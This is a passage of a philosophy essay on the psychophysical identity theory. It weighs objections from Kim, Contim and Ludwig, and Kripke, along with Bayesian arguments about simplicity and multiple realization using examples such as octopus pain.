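Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument supports the identity theory, but he rejected this way of arguing for it. He thought identities explain nothing and only let us describe in new words what we have already explained.

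Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig (2013), in *Identités psychophysiques et inférence à la meilleure explication*, illustrate his point with the French comics artist Jean Giraud, who also drew under the name Moebius. Suppose that biologists have explained, from his genes and his childhood, why Giraud is 1.75 metres tall. If a fan then asks why Moebius is 1.75 metres tall, we can answer by adding that Moebius is Giraud. But only the genes and the childhood explain the height, because Giraud's height and Moebius's height are the same thing.

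The philosopher Jared Bates replied that the correlation between pain and N is different, because we can derive it from the identity alone. If M is N, then anyone who has M has N, and anyone who has N has M. In symbols,

from M = N, it follows that for every person x, Mx ↔ Nx,

where Mx means that x is in pain and Nx means that x is in N. But if M really is N, we can also replace "M" with "N" in the conclusion, which gives Nx ↔ Nx. That is true by logic, whatever pain is. Contim and Ludwig conclude that the identity doesn't explain the correlation. It removes the need for an explanation. Smart had made a similar remark in 1959, that "You cannot correlate something with itself."

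Contim and Ludwig turn this into a dilemma. Identity theorists usually say that nobody has to explain why pain is brain state N, since nothing explains why a thing is itself. But then nobody has to explain why pain accompanies N either, and the correlation can't be evidence for the identity. If the correlation does need explaining, because "pain" and "N" present the same fact in different ways, then the identity needs explaining for the same reason. If identity theorists can't explain it, they have to accept it as a brute fact, as dualists accept their laws linking brain states to mental states.

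Morris (2011), in *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda*, finds the same tension. If it matters how we present a fact, an identity can have an explanation too, although perhaps not a deep one. For example, we could explain why Mark Twain is Sam Clemens by pointing out that each is Samuel Langhorne. Morris suggests that identity theorists should not worry about admitting this, because it may do their theory little harm.

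Hohwy has a better answer to the charge that there is nothing to explain, which is that the *evidence* for a correlation needs explaining. In the experiment with the heated probe, the scanner and the volunteer's button agreed on 960 of 1,000 trials. A scanner reading and a button press are separate events, even if N and the pain are not, so their agreement is not trivial. The identity theory explains it, because a single state affects both the scanner and the button.

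This answers only half of the dilemma, because dualists can explain the agreement too. An epiphenomenalist will say that N affects both the scanner and the button. An interactionist will say that N affects the scanner directly and the button through the pain. The identity theory explains the evidence, but so far no better than its rivals do.

### How scientists use identities

Eronen objects that scientists propose identities because two things share some striking property, not merely because they occur together. James Clerk Maxwell calculated that electromagnetic waves travel at about the speed of light, and concluded in 1865 that light is an electromagnetic wave. In 1969, researchers described very rare cells in cat retinas whose sluggish response simply grew as the light grew brighter. Other researchers later found cells that contain the pigment melanopsin, are about as rare, and respond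 in the same way. These are probably the same cells as those described in 1969.

Each of these proposals led to tests. If light is an electromagnetic wave, electromagnetic waves should bend and reflect as light does, and Heinrich Hertz showed in the 1880s that they do. Without a shared property, a perfect correlation can be misleading. An animal has a heart if and only if it has a circulatory system, but having a heart is not the same as having a circulatory system.

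Researchers could look for striking properties that pain and N share. For example, people can distinguish how strong a pain is from how unpleasant it is, and Contim and Ludwig report that neuroscientists associate the two with different parts of the cortex. Some philosophers recommend the identity theory as a working assumption, and it gives researchers a reason to look for such divisions. But a dualist who expects orderly laws linking brain and mind would look for them too. Finding them would therefore be weaker evidence for identity than the matching speeds of light and electromagnetic waves were for Maxwell's theory that light is electromagnetic. Maxwell had no rival who predicted the same speeds while denying that theory.

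The philosopher Brandon Towl raises a more practical difficulty. Activity in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, correlates with thirst, but relations other than identity can explain this. The activity may help to cause thirst, for example, as retinal activity helps to cause visual experience. Towl thinks identity theorists face a choice between weak correlations, which don't support an identity, and perfect ones, which are too few to support a general theory. Better recordings might one day reveal a larger number of perfect correlations, but the objections of Kim and of Contim and Ludwig apply even if every correlation is perfect.

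### An identity by definition

David Lewis and David Armstrong took a different route in the 1960s. They thought that the word "pain" already tells us what to look for, namely a state that typically results from injury and makes people try to avoid whatever hurt them. If so, the identity follows from a definition and a discovery:

1. Pain is whatever state has this role.
2. Neuroscientists find that N has this role.
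3. Therefore, pain is N.

This argument doesn't rely on a correlation, and its premises explain why pain is N, so the identity isn't left as a brute fact. Scientists explained water in much the same way, by finding that H2O does what water does. They didn't have to explain all of water's properties before they accepted the identity. Contim and Ludwig point out that physicists have only recently explained why water is transparent.

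The disagreement is about the definition of pain. Hill, Block and many other identity theorists agree with dualists that "pain" means a certain feeling, and that no description of a role captures what the feeling is like. Contim and Ludwig reply that this view conflicts with the identity theorists' best argument, which starts from the claim that pain has physical effects. If identity theorists know those effects, they can write down a role and use it to define pain. But someone can know what a thing does without defining it that way. A man may know that his neighbour repairs violins, although "my neighbour" doesn't mean "the person who repairs violins".

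### Is the simpler theory more likely to be true?

Smart accepted that "there is no conceivable experiment" that could decide between materialism and epiphenomenalism. Experiments can show that pains depend on the brain rather than the heart or the liver, but they cannot show that pains are brain processes, so he relied on simplicity to choose between the two views.

Smart could not believe that science might explain everything in physical terms except sensations. Sensations would then be "nomological danglers", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher Herbert Feigl for things connected to the rest of nature by special laws. Smart found these laws odd too. He expected the basic laws of nature to describe simple things such as particles, but a law linking brain state N to pain would have to mention an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons. A dualist might hope for a simpler law, perhaps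 one linking experience to the way a system integrates information, but nobody has yet established one.

Smart compared dualism to the theory of Philip Gosse, a Victorian naturalist who believed that God created the world a few thousand years ago, complete with fossils and eroded cliffs. No evidence can refute this theory, but scientists reject it because it leaves millions of facts unexplained, such as the shape of pterodactyl bones. The comparison is fair if a dualist needs a separate law for every kind of experience, but much less fair if a few laws cover them all, because Gosse had no law from which anyone could work out the shape of a bone.

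Kriegel asks why simplicity should make a theory more likely to be true. In some cases, the reason is clear. For example, humans and monkeys both have tailbones, which needed to evolve only once if the two have a common ancestor, but twice if they don't. Two independent events are less likely to both happen than either one is to happen at all. If their probabilities are 70% and 50%, the probability of both is 35%.

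But this reasoning is about the number of *events*. Both accounts of the tailbone involve the same kinds of thing, but one requires an extra coincidence. The identity theory and dualism instead disagree about how many *kinds* of thing exist, and Kriegel sees no reason to think a world with one kind is more probable than a world with two. He cites the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen, who thought it absurd to suppose that the world is more likely to be simple than complicated.

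The rules of probability don't make identity theory more likely than dualism. Dualism claims that there are separate experiences as well as brain states, but identity theory also makes a second claim, that there are *no* separate experiences. Similarly, a house is more likely to have a kitchen than to have both a kitchen and a cellar, but that doesn't mean it is more likely to have a kitchen and no cellar. To work that out, we would need to know how common cellars are, and nobody can survey other universes to find out how common separate experiences are.

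### Ten laws and ten identities

Bayes' theorem gives a precise way to ask how much evidence should change our opinions. Let I be the identity theory, D dualism and E the evidence. Then

p(I | E) / p(D | E) = [p(E | I) / p(E | D)] × [p(I) / p(D)].

The last fraction is the odds before seeing the evidence, and the first is the odds afterwards. The middle fraction compares how strongly the two theories predicted the evidence.

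Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.6 for the identity theory and 0.4 for dualism, ignoring other theories. The odds are then 3 to 2 in favor of the identity theory. If both theories give every possible result the same probability, the ratio of those probabilities is always 1, so the odds stay at 3 to 2 whatever the data. Someone who started at 2 to 3 would also stay there, so the data would never lead the two people to agree.

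Perhaps dualism should get a lower probability because dualists have to choose their laws. If any of ten neural states, N1 to N10, might go with pain, a dualist has ten possible laws. If these seem equally likely, each gets a probability of 0.04. An experiment then shows that pain goes with N7, which rules out nine of the laws. If the identity theory had predicted N7 all along, it would keep its 0.6, while dualism would keep only 0.04. The odds in favor of the identity theory would rise to 15 to 1.

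But most identity theorists couldn't have predicted N7. They too had ten possibilities: that pain is N1, that it is N2, and so on. Each has a probability of 0.06, and the experiment rules out nine of them.

| What identity theorists could say beforehand | Identity theory keeps | Dualism keeps | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain must be N7 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 15 to 1 |
| Pain is one of the ten states | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3 to 2 |

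Chalmers and Jackson made the related point in 2001 that if we have to discover an identity by experiment and can't explain it, we use it in reasoning the same way we use a law, even though identities and laws are different kinds of things.

Lewis and Armstrong could claim the first row. If "pain" means the state with a certain role, they could work out from the neuroscience alone that the state is N7. But a dualist could propose a law that pain accompanies whichever state has that role. With this law, the dualist could also identify N7 in advance, and the odds would return to 3 to 2.

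Identity theory does have one real advantage, since it allows fewer possibilities. If pain is N7, then N7 can never occur without it. A dualist can also consider looser laws, for example that N7 brings pain only 80% of the time. Suppose a dualist divides dualism's 0.4 equally among ten strict laws and ten loose ones, so that each gets 0.02. With perfect instruments, researchers then observe N7 ten times, and pain accompanies it every time. If the loose law were true, the probability of this result would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. That law's share therefore falls to about 0.002, while the strict law's stays at 0.02. The identity of pain with N7 keeps its 0.06, so the odds of identity over dualism rise from 3:2 to about 2.7:1. More observations would bring them close to 3:1.

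Perfect correlations would not count against a dualist who believed from the start that the laws linking brain states to mental states are all strict. They are therefore evidence against some forms of dualism, but not against the form that identity theorists most need to refute. To prefer identity to that form, identity theorists have to start by treating identity as more probable, and Kriegel asked whether simplicity justifies doing so.

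### Kripke's argument

If we had a conclusive argument that pain could exist without N, the odds wouldn't matter. Smart considered a simple argument of this kind, in which someone imagines turning to stone and still having aches and pains. He replied that he could also imagine that lightning is not an electrical discharge, although it is, so being able to imagine something shows only what our words mean.

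Smart assumed that pain just *happens* to be a brain process. In the early 1970s, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that no identity just happens to be true. If Moebius is Jean Giraud, then nobody could have met one without meeting the other. Giraud might never have used the name Moebius, but he would still have been the same man. In the same way, if water is H2O, there could be no water without H2O. We needed experiments to discover that water is H2O, but it could not have been anything else.

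Applied to pain, this gives a short argument:

1. If M is N, then M could not possibly occur without N.
2. M could possibly occur without N.
3. Therefore, M is not N.

Most identity theorists now accept the first premise, so they have to reject the second. We can easily explain why water without H2O seems possible when it isn't. When we think we are imagining it, we are really imagining some other clear liquid that looks and tastes like water. Kripke argued that no such explanation works for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. If a woman imagines feeling pain without N, she can't be mistaking some other state for pain.

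The most common reply is that people have two ways of thinking about a single state. A *phenomenal concept* is a way of thinking about an experience that someone acquires by having that experience. A neuroscientist who has never had a toothache can learn everything about the brain state involved and still lack the phenomenal concept of a toothache. Since people acquire the two concepts separately, they can't tell from the concepts alone that both apply to the same thing. They can therefore imagine the pain without the brain state, even if one could never occur without the other.

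This reply faces a difficulty that goes back to an objection Smart credited to the philosopher Max Black. People usually have two ways of thinking about one thing because they know two facts about it. For example, we may think of Giraud as a man born in a certain town and as the artist who drew certain comics. If the woman thinks of N as a pattern of firing and also as something that hurts, hurting seems to be a further fact about N, and perhaps not a physical one.

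Smart answered Black's objection by arguing that reports of experience leave open what kind of thing they are about. Someone who reports an orange after-image is saying that something is going on in her like what goes on when she really sees an orange. Her report may be about a brain process without mentioning one, just as "someone is in the room" may be about the doctor without mentioning a doctor. Smart was less confident of this answer than of his answers to the other objections. Many later identity theorists say instead that a phenomenal concept picks out the experience directly, without describing it.

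Hohwy offers another explanation of why the connection between pain and the brain seems accidental. As long as we can't exclude vacant reports, N might occur without any pain, so we can't be sure that the two are the same. This explanation works well for imagining somebody else's brain without their pain, but less well for imagining one's own pain without N, because someone who imagines that isn't relying on anyone's report.

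In *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, the philosopher Thomas Polger reviews the theory after fifty years and argues that Kripke's objection begs the question. Identity theorists believe that pain without N is impossible, so merely asserting that it is possible gives them no reason to change their minds. But a dualist could reply that identity theorists also beg the question if their only reason for calling it impossible is that pain is N.

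If the account of phenomenal concepts is right, people would find it easy to imagine pain without N whether or not the two were identical. Being able to imagine it would then favour neither theory, so anyone who started with odds of 3 to 2 should keep them. Dualists reject the account because they think that a person in pain knows what pain is in itself and can see that it needn't involve neurons. No brain scan could settle the disagreement, because both sides agree about every case in which people have felt pain.

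### Does an octopus have N?

The other main objection is that creatures with very different brains might feel the same pain. Philosophers call this multiple realization. Computers built from valves, transistors or microchips can all run a program that squares a number, so the program can't be identical to any one of these kinds of machinery. In 1967, Hilary Putnam argued that the same is true of pain. He thought that octopuses certainly feel pain, even though their brains differ greatly from ours, and concluded that pain can't be one kind of brain state.

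To refute type identity in this way, researchers would have to find the same kind of experience with two different kinds of neural state.

| | Same kind of neural state | Different kinds of neural state |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of experience | Fits type identity | Multiple realization |
| Different kinds of experience | Conflicts with type identity | Fits type identity |

Polger argues that Putnam had weak evidence for two things we would need to know: that an octopus and a woman have the same kind of pain, and that their neural states differ in kind. It is hard to show even that an octopus feels anything. The animals look very different, but both have eyes and neurons, so we can't assume that their brains have nothing relevant in common.

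It also matters how finely we sort the states. Polák and Marvan point out that "pain" covers throbbing, stabbing and burning pains. Their narrowest category, the minimal type, groups experiences that a person can barely tell apart, such as two pinpricks that feel just the same. If we count a woman's throbbing ankle and an octopus's injured arm as the same kind of experience because both are pains, we should sort brain states just as broadly. Two hearts may differ in size and shape and still both be hearts. Drawing on work by Lawrence Shapiro, Polger adds that variation in brain states would be a problem for the identity theory only if the states were so different that no neurological law covered them all, while the experiences remained similar enough to count as one kind.

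Lewis replied differently, by accepting narrower kinds. Perhaps pain in humans is one kind of brain state and pain in octopuses is another, so that there is no single state they share. Raatikainen's *Can the Mental Be Causally Efficacious?* raises two problems for this. The physical basis of a mental state may vary even within one person, for example when the brain reorganizes after an injury. We might then need a separate kind for each person at each time, which would be useless to science. Narrow kinds also make it hard to state general truths. Anyone who wants to reach the Andromeda Galaxy, and believes that teleportation is the only way, will probably try to get teleported. That seems true of humans, aliens and androids alike, and it is about wanting and believing in general rather than a human or android kind of either.

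This example is about beliefs and desires, for which multiple realization is most plausible. It is easier to suppose that beliefs are defined by what they do than that pains are. Place and Smart defended the identity theory only for sensations and similar experiences, and thought that beliefs were tendencies to behave in certain ways. Someone could partly follow them by accepting type identity for pains while allowing that the same belief can have different physical bases.

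We could instead give up type identity and keep token identity, which allows the pains of women and octopuses to have nothing physical in common. But token identity explains much less of the correlation we began with, which was between *kinds* of state. If all we know is that each pain is some brain event, we still don't know why pains of this kind always go with N.

Polger points out that these arguments, unlike Kripke's, appeal to scientific evidence. Experiments can therefore bear on multiple realization. Suppose an injury destroys the part of the woman's brain in which N normally occurs, and she stops feeling a certain kind of pain. Months later the pain returns, and she says it feels as it did before. Researchers could find out whether other neurons now fire in the same pattern, in which case N has only moved, or whether her brain now does something quite different. The second result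 would be evidence that one kind of pain can have two physical bases, provided she remembers the earlier pain correctly.

Replacing her neurons with silicon chips would in one respect be a worse test than a natural recovery, although it might look better because a chip is so unlike a neuron. If engineers designed the chips to pass on exactly the same signals as the neurons, she would report the same pain whether or not she still felt it. After a natural recovery, nobody has arranged in advance for her reports to stay the same.

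Even clear evidence of multiple realization wouldn't favour dualism. As Raatikainen notes, people who accept multiple realization usually become non-reductive physicalists, who think that different brain states can make up the same kind of pain. A dualist could say instead that a separate law links each of these brain states to pain.
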